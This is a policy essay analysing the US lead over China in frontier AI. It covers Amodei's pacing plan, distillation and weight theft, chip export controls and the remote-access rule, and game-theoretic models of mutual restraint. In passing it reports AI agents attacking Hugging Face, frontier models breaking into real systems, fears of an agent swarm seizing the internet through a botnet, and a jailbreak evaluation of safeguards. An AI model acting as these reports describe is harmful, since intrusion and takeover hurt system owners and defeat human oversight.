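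Epoch and the British institute date models by public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, and it adds roughly two months to the lead to account for this. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. That may be too pessimistic, but a two-month error is more than a quarter of a seven-month lead, which matters to anyone planning to slow down only by the length of the lead.

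### Amodei's case for a larger lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to make models more capable at a slower pace. One reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

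Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling powerful AI from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
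2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that the second step, pacing among democracies, "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists some of his proposals for this, including withholding advanced chips from China and preventing unauthorized copying of American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's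 3 steps to pace AI development* adds stronger protection against theft.

A country can use up its lead only once. With a seven-month lead, American companies could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before Chinese companies moving at an unchanged pace caught up. Amodei's year or two is longer than seven months, so he needs a larger lead, a slower China, or both. Anthropic seems to have a larger lead in mind. According to TokenFeed's *Anthropic warns Washington*, the company's favorable scenario for 2028 has America 12 to 24 months ahead, after closing loopholes in its export controls and legislating against copying.

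Amodei fears a Chinese lead partly for military reasons. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as warning that China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But the measured gap is seven months, about a fifth as long, and we can infer little from the comparison about what so short a lead would do. Bauschard also points out that drones need factories, minerals, engineers and supply lines, so a country could have the better model and still have fewer and worse drones.

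In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers neglect the risk of losing control of AI, and doubts that American companies are as careful as he claims. The second objection is hard to dismiss after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into real systems. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on cheaper Chinese competitors. Amodei could still be right about the lead, but this commercial interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell AI models.

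In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants the US government to keep its export controls while working with China's government on safety.

### How far ahead is far enough

Zilan Qian replied to Amodei in ChinaTalk in December. On a trip to Washington, several people had told her that America could slow down more comfortably once it was further ahead. When she asked how far ahead, no one had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is always "further". She thinks the cause is more psychological than technical, because people who fear losing to China treat every Chinese strength as a sign that the lead is about to disappear.

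Amodei's argument supplies part of an answer. A country that wants to slow down by a year while its rival doesn't slow down at all needs a lead of a year, plus a margin for measurement error. But there is no agreed figure for how long the slowdown should be, so an official can accept the argument and still postpone the slowdown indefinitely.

Qian examines six Chinese strengths that Americans cite, including talent, electricity and data. She argues that none of these three would let China overtake America during a slowdown, though her figures support this better for some of the three than for others.

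On talent, Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but the sample leaves out people who never emigrated. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that more and more of them are staying there, which is compatible with Qian's figures. Qian adds that DeepSeek has a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, but this is a less convincing sign of weakness, since those few people built a model that was only months behind.

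Qian accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but answers that it generates less per person and that Chinese industry uses almost two thirds of the supply. The per-person comparison doesn't tell us much, because a data center needs a large supply in one place, which a country that builds power plants quickly can provide. Her stronger point is that electricity is useless for AI without chips. As long as China is short of advanced chips and memory, extra power mainly helps it run less efficient chips.

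On data, she notes that only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train on much the same internet, most of it Western. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, which outsiders can't search, but WeChat's owner, Tencent, also builds AI models and may have more Chinese data than that figure implies. Qian also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that initial training took 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 7 percent by late 2026, while later refinement rises from 5 to 55 percent. If these outside estimates are even roughly right, a large stock of raw text matters much less than it did, and specialized training material matters more. Chinese developers still buy some of that material, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms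 help supply it.

Her argument is strongest against the idea that a hidden Chinese advantage will soon close the gap. It is weaker against people who worry mainly about which country uses AI most widely in factories and armies, rather than which has the best model. A slowdown at the frontier could leave that competition largely unchanged, but American officials would still care about losing it.

### What safety rules would cost

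David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has said that America is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to work out how much safety rules would shorten America's lead. He starts from the estimate that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years.

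He then estimates the cost of the rules in the main American safety bills of that year, which would require developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic dangers. He guesses that the tests would cost about $25 million, or about a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion or more that OpenAI might spend training its next major model. People at AI companies told him that the full cost, including complexity and delay, might be ten times higher, or 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for future demands such as outside audits. If training costs 2 percent more, America can train a model 9.8 times as large as China's instead of 10 times.

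By Alexander's conversion, that difference equals three to six days of lead. Each multiplication of computing power by the same factor adds the same amount of time, so if a factor of 10 adds 12 to 24 months, a factor of 1.02 adds less than 1 percent of that. His assumption about the American advantage has held up reasonably well. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the current ratio at about 16 and expects a ratio of that size to produce a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would produce a lead of about 11 months, slightly below Alexander's range.

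The estimated cost of the rules is the less reliable input. OpenAI's new monitoring system added a burden of 20 percent. By Alexander's conversion of cost into time, a similar burden on all of a company's training would use up one to two months of lead. He allows that his cost estimate might be ten times too low and that there might eventually be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10 percent to the cost of training would more than double it, using up about five to ten months of lead.

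The cost of a rule is also a poor measure of the delay it causes. A rule that required three months of testing before release might cost very little, but customers would wait three months longer for each model. Developers could keep working on the next model in the meantime, so a release delay reduces the technical lead less than a pause in training does.

Alexander's calculation is a good answer to the claim that publishing a safety policy would make America lose the race to China. It doesn't show that America could keep its lead through the slowdown Amodei wants, which is about a hundred times longer than the few days by which Alexander's rules would delay it. His comparison of the rules with exports of advanced chips to China is better, since those exports could shrink America's advantage in computing power far more than any safety bill he discusses.

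### Learning from the leader's models

America's lead in models is shorter than its lead in chips would suggest, probably in large part because of copying. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. It works best when those answers include the intermediate reasoning, which shows the weaker model how to reach the solution. Companies also use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

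The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about six and a half months of the 13-month lead that American computing power should provide. ChinaTalk describes the evidence for this estimate as scarce but suspects that the benefit of following is larger, because Chinese developers can also read about techniques that have already worked, buy training material cheaply once it is no longer new, or steal secrets.

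Chinese companies dispute some of this. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's improvements to design changes and denies that they came from distillation. Most of the detailed accusations come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are losing customers to these models. But the alleged copying is very large. Besides the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February, ChinaTalk cites a campaign of 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba in September.

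American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find ways around the new defenses. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign servers. Hiding the reasoning also protects coding less well than some other skills, because the customer has to see the code and the steps the model takes, and a copier can test which code works.

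If Chinese progress depends on American progress, a slowdown shrinks America's lead by less than Amodei's rule implies. If American developers gave up half their computing power, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from 16 to 8. The expected lead would fall from 13 months to just under 10, because each halving of the ratio shortens it by a little over three months. If Chinese developers still closed half the lead by copying, America would be about five months ahead instead of six and a half. If copying still gained them six and a half months, America would be about three months ahead.

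A complete stop would use up the lead more slowly, too. Chinese developers could match the last American model by copying in about six and a half months, but then they would have nothing better to copy. Relying on their own computing power, they would pass that level about 13 months after the stop began. The 13-month estimate is probably too long, since a copied model would help them with new research. On these figures, American developers could stop for between six and 13 months before China moved ahead, and only the upper end of that range reaches the year Amodei hopes for.

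Delaying releases looks even better from this point of view. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the real gap would probably hold and might even widen. However, the gap would look smaller to the public because the best American models would be unreleased. That could make the delay hard to defend politically even if it worked.

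### Stolen weights

Theft could remove the lead in a single day. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model, including skills that would be hard to distill. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Theft of American models is a serious possibility, because RAND judges that companies can't yet protect them against the most capable state hackers. In "The Free World Must Prevail," part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories drastically improved their security. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model for many users and to build a better one. America would keep its advantage in computing power, so its developers would probably rebuild their lead if they kept working at full speed. A theft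 during a long pause would do more damage, because they couldn't rebuild the lead without ending the pause.

Delaying releases also gives attackers more time to steal valuable unreleased models from company servers. A slowdown therefore needs better security than a race does, and some safety rules would help provide it. Alexander notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights, and he thinks it is too early to tell whether safety rules would shorten or lengthen America's lead.

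### When AI speeds up AI research

All these estimates assume that a month of work will produce about as much progress next year as it does now. If AI takes over much of AI research, a month of work would produce more progress, so a lead that stayed at seven months would mean a larger difference in ability.

The lag could also grow, because automated researchers run on chips and China has far fewer. Suppose a new American model doubles the speed of research and a Chinese company builds its equal seven months later. By then, American developers have made progress that would have taken 14 months at the old speed. If the Chinese company's research speeds up by only 50 percent, it needs more than nine months to make the same progress. But China might do better than that, because writing software is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, and ChinaTalk considers it the area where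 Chinese models have copied most and are closest to American ones.

Aschenbrenner concluded that every month of lead would matter for safety, because a country in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution. A country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its AI safe. But a pause gives up more progress as research speeds up. If research doubles in speed, a one-month pause gives up two months of progress at the old rate, so a government that saves its lead for the most dangerous period may be even less willing to use it then.

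This creates a conflict in Amodei's plan, because letting AI improve AI may be the fastest way to widen the lead but is also what he most wants to slow down. Export controls and better security would avoid the conflict, since they hold China back without making American AI more dangerous.

Even so, a larger lead isn't necessarily safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it can raise enmity faster than it increases caution. Katzke and Futerman warned that it can also tempt a rival to strike first. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei wants a large lead so that American companies have time to be careful, but Beijing might act before they have used that time.

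## Export controls: staying ahead by limiting China's computing power

Export controls on chips are Washington's main tool for lengthening its lead over China. Presidents Biden and Trump have both used them, though Trump has also relaxed them. Supporters hope to extend the lead from months to a year or two, so that the US could slow AI development and still stay ahead. Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and make it less willing to accept limits on AI.

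### Why a government can control chips

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make chips easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. The first is that large collections of chips are detectable. A data center of the type OpenAI used to train GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centers of that size in 2023. Some companies have put data centers underground, but nobody had shown that this works for an AI supercomputer.

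Chips are also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

The third property is that inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs, whereas researchers' talent has no agreed measure.

Finally, very few companies make the best chips. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC did about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, and South Korea's Samsung did the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars, so a newcomer can't quickly build a substitute.

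Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Countable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Most of these factories are outside the United States. Washington controls their exports through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. This works as long as Taiwan, the Netherlands and other allies cooperate.

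The four properties also make chips useful for checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement. Controlling chips is much less effective against small uses of AI. A government can limit large training runs and popular services this way, but it can't easily stop someone from running a stolen or downloaded model, because one copy of a finished model runs on a few chips.

### From the first controls to the licensed H200

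The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the first rules on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. The rules restricted a chip only if both its calculating speed and the speed of its connections to other chips exceeded set limits. Nvidia soon designed two fast chips for China, the A800 and H800, that remained legal because their connections were slower. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) tightened the rules and dropped connection speed from the test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly.

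Biden's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which aimed to manage the global spread of computing power. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for close allies. As Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains, the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

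Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In 2025 his administration blocked exports of the H20, allowed them again a few months later, and in December announced that it would allow the H200, which is more than six times as fast. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the official argument that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), chips made abroad must enter the United States, where the importer pays a 25 percent duty, before they can go on to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

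### Renting what they couldn't buy

All these rules governed shipments, so a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that by May 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers on chips they could not legally import.

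The best-known supplier of such computing power is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China, but Megaspeed denies it. On November 12, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Reuters reported the same day that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve space in overseas data centers before the US government acted.

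BIS announced its rule a few days later, and it took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. These are Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

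The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review (2026). For example, the operator of a Malaysian data center that has served only local banks would need American permission to rent a large block of chips to Alibaba, even if another company imported the chips. Data centers that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

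The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content. ByteDance could presumably still rent chips abroad to choose which videos people see on TikTok, but not to train a chatbot. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exemption for American-run data centers in the part of the rule about rented computing power, though early press reports had suggested one.

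Another part requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS can add more countries.

The rule also formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. That control was never enforced, so little changes in practice, but American export law no longer has a provision specifically for the weights of frontier models.

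A court could still strike down part of the new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it once doubted it had that authority. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS might also enforce the rule half-heartedly if it had little part in writing it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

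### What 12 million means

The limit on rented computing power is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP from its top speed and the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast and gets the same score. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring higher just by using less precise numbers.

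The aggregate is the sum over all the chips, so a limit of 12 million allows about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. This is close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed, so the limit is also about 750 H200s.

At 16-bit precision, 750 of these chips perform about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at full speed. Large training runs typically use about 40 percent of a chip's top speed, so the 750 chips would perform roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so a Chinese company renting just under the limit would need more than two years to repeat a training run that OpenAI finished in 2022. It would need almost 11 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's old reporting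 rule.

The limit is very low compared with the hundred thousand or more chips in the largest American clusters. WilmerHale points out that even the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a license. The new rule also adds up the computing power that all covered customers receive at a data center, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each at the same one would together exceed the limit.

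A company could still rent 700 chips from each of 20 separate data centers. That would help little with training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and BIS counts linked data centers that share work as one. It would be more useful for running finished models, since each data center can serve users independently. The rule should therefore hinder training more than deployment. Better algorithms will also weaken it over time by letting developers build a model as good as GPT-4 with fewer operations.

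### Smuggling

Controls on rental won't stop people from shipping chips to China illegally. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. If a server with eight advanced chips costs about $300,000, that would be roughly 67,000 chips. Introl, drawing on work by the think tank CNAS, reports that Chinese factories will make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. A single alleged smuggling operation may therefore have supplied about a sixth as many chips as Chinese factories will make in 2026. This estimate is rough because prices and chip types vary, and it assumes the allegations are true.

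Nobody knows how many banned chips have been smuggled into China, and the cases that reach court may involve only the least careful smugglers. Anthropic says DeepSeek has also been accused, by US officials and in news reports, of training its latest model on banned chips.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed had long since received its chips by November 2026, when the two departments were still promising to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", as NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia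 fallout* (2026) reports.

BIS now also claims that some of the rentals were already illegal, because an older rule required a license when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

Foreign governments will have to help enforce the controls. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia went on to other destinations, and Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American agents have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. Large data centers are fairly easy to detect because they can draw 100 megawatts of power, but a crate of servers in a warehouse is harder to find.

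### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic's *2028* compares two scenarios. In the favorable one, America is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the US government neither closes the loopholes in its export controls nor stops the copying of American models. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and military.

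The argument depends on compute being the one ingredient China lacks. Anthropic grants that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. But in an analysis it cites, Huawei's projected output of computing power is only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, measured in total processing performance (TPP). Huawei's output could still grow between those years, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

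The comparison leaves out chips made by other Chinese companies and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic also cites a study's projection that America will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens the controls. The Institute for Progress puts the current ratio higher, at 16. The estimates clearly count different things, but both put America far ahead.

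Anthropic's best evidence comes from Chinese executives, who say a shortage of compute holds them back and blame export controls for it. One, from a large cloud company, said access to American chips has a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives have some reason to exaggerate, since a chip shortage is a good excuse for a weaker model, but they are unlikely to invent a problem that makes their companies less attractive to investors.

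Some critics think a chip shortage forces Chinese developers to find cleverer methods. Anthropic answers that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. That seems right, if incomplete. If a new method makes every chip twice as useful, it helps the country with more chips at least as much once developers there learn about it. American developers usually do, because Chinese companies often publish their methods.

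Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that a large lead would make AI safer. It doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they were ahead, noting that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a test by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test is good evidence about protection against misuse, but weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers would lose control of a powerful model, a problem American companies have not solved either.

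### What licensed sales would do

The H200 decision is a useful test of how much the controls matter. Introl reports that CNAS considered sales of 850,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories are expected to make in 2026. These sales would bring China's supply to more than three times domestic production. If China's total stock of compute also tripled, the American advantage would fall from 16 times to about five times. On the Institute for Progress's figures, this would shorten the expected lead by about five months. The true effect would be smaller, because China already has older, smuggled and rented chips, so 850,000 more would not triple its total stock.

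The sales could also leave American companies with fewer chips. The H200 and Nvidia's newer B200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The Institute for Progress calculates that if suppliers can't make more of it, every 100,000 H200s for China would delay about 75,000 B200s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so America would give up 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The assumption of a fixed supply is extreme, because memory makers are likely to expand production, though not immediately.

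So far, however, the H200 has done little for China. In January 2026 Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, but on November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of orders, without giving a figure, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed the weak demand to China's wish to develop its own chips, where he said it was "many years behind".

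That explanation is plausible, because Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. A Chinese official who wants Huawei to succeed has to give it customers, even if that slows the country's AI for a few years.

Rental may be another reason H200 orders are low. A company that could use a Blackwell chip in Malaysia had little need for an older H200 at home, and the rush to reserve overseas data centers shows that Chinese demand for American computing power was still strong in November. If rental is part of the explanation, H200 orders should rise now that renting is harder. If orders stay low, Bessent's explanation will look more likely, and Beijing will have shown that it accepts slower progress in exchange for independence.

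### Whether the controls build up Huawei

Nvidia mainly objects that the controls help create a Chinese competitor. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips and software because Nvidia's were better. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in about four years, and he called the controls a failure. Nvidia loses billions of dollars in sales because of the controls, so its opinion is weak evidence on its own. But Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing compute, also list decoupling as a risk. Once China has a separate supply chain, Washington can no longer use chips to influence it.

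Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips long before the controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014 and announced the Made in China 2025 plan a year later. This shows that China wanted independence anyway, but the controls may still have made a difference. State money can build a factory, but a chip designer also needs demanding customers who report faults and write software for its products, and the controls have given Huawei such customers.

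Whether Huawei can serve these customers depends mostly on the separate controls on chipmaking machines. China has no EUV lithography machines and makes little high-bandwidth memory. It produces advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines, which take more steps and waste more chips. Anthropic wants to restrict the sale and servicing of the older machines too. Banning American chips creates demand for Chinese ones, which Chinese factories can't meet if they are denied the machines. If the machine controls fail badly, the chip controls will help Huawei by giving it customers it can supply.

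Selling American chips to China could also help Huawei. In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese developers use American chips while China exports its own, which fill cheap data centers in poorer countries. Chinese factories now make too few chips to supply both domestic and foreign buyers, so every H200 sold to China could free a Huawei chip for export.

The case for export controls depends largely on when the most dangerous period of AI development comes. If it comes before about 2030, as Anthropic expects, delaying China by a year or two matters more than what Huawei can make in 2035. Someone who expects slower progress should worry more that the controls give China a reason to build a complete chip industry that no foreign government can cut off.

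### How the controls look from Beijing

In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead as it had tried to do before. In March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China.

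If US policy is to keep the largest possible lead, no amount of Chinese restraint would end the controls. Anthropic's favorable scenario, in which Chinese AI companies no longer compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies, has the same problem. Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and wants peaceful relations, but a Chinese official could reasonably read that scenario as a plan to hold China back. The controls may still be justified, but they can also increase the enmity that makes a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

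Export controls could also discourage cooperation in a more practical way. An agreement that froze AI at its current level would leave China permanently behind, and Chinese officials may suspect that this is the purpose of any proposal to slow down. Washington, for its part, may see less need to make concessions if it believes it can slow China without China's consent.

Anthropic, by contrast, thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage. It gives no historical example, and the history of nuclear arms control fits this view poorly. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, but agreed to limit its missile launchers in 1972, after it had caught up. A country that is behind may hope to catch up before negotiating.

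Still, the controls have not prevented every agreement. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new rule took effect, and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But this agreement did not require either country to give up chips or slow its research. One that did would be a much better test of whether the controls make agreements harder to reach.

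### Whether Washington could trade them

The two governments have bargained over export controls before. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, and China responded with new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, each side suspended its measure for a year. The American suspension took effect on November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The deal exchanged one economic concession for another and included no promise about AI safety.

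Beijing has repeatedly objected to the controls when AI was on the agenda. In October 2023, a day after Washington tightened them, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". China protested against American restrictions at the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 Xi again asked Washington to loosen the controls. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi's remarks to Trump in Shenzhen from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The quoted remarks concern security risks and keeping AI under human control. They don't mention chips, but Xi may have raised the subject in private.

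Neither government has publicly proposed that China accept limits on its AI in exchange for chips, and Bessent presented the military agreement and the tighter controls as separate matters. Such a trade would be difficult for both sides. The H200 is probably worth little to Beijing as a concession if Chinese companies aren't buying it. Blackwell chips and lithography machines are worth much more, but supplying them would reduce America's lead more. Senators are considering proposals on license reviews and chip tracking, and if Congress writes the controls into law, a president will have less to bargain with. Chinese negotiators would also wonder whether the next president would honor the deal.

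Rented computing power would be the easiest concession to withdraw. Washington can revoke a license for a Malaysian data center, and the operator can then cut off the Chinese customer the same day, whereas chips already sold to China can't be recalled. The November rule already allows for this, since BIS will decide on applications case by case and could grant more while China kept to an agreement, then stop if China broke it. The main weakness is that any model the customer had already trained would remain in China.

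## When rivals can hold back together without losing ground

An agreement that makes both the United States and China safer can still fail if one gains more from it than the other. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains. A government worried about relative gains considers both whether an agreement leaves it better off, which is its absolute gain, and whether its rival would gain more and might later exploit the difference.

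The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988. If a country gains *V* from an agreement and its partner gains *W*, the country values the agreement at

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *k* measures how much it cares about the gap. Suppose a deal on AI is worth 3 to Washington and 5 to Beijing. If Washington's *k* is 0, it accepts. If its *k* is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 4, or −1, and Washington refuses something that would have made Americans better off. Countries that think they may one day fight each other probably have a high *k*.

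No real government cares only about the gap between itself and its rival, which leaves the US and China some room to agree on preventing disasters that would hurt them both. A government that did care only about the gap wouldn't mind a disaster that hurt both countries equally, because the gap would stay the same.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

How much room there is depends on what a country gets by racing while its rival holds back. The payoffs in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

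| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This country restrains itself while the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

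In the trust dilemma, racing alone brings only 2.5, because the country that races also suffers from any disaster its haste causes. Each country's best response is now to do what its rival does. If the rival restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is 50 percent, a country would still race, even though both countries would rather hold back together.

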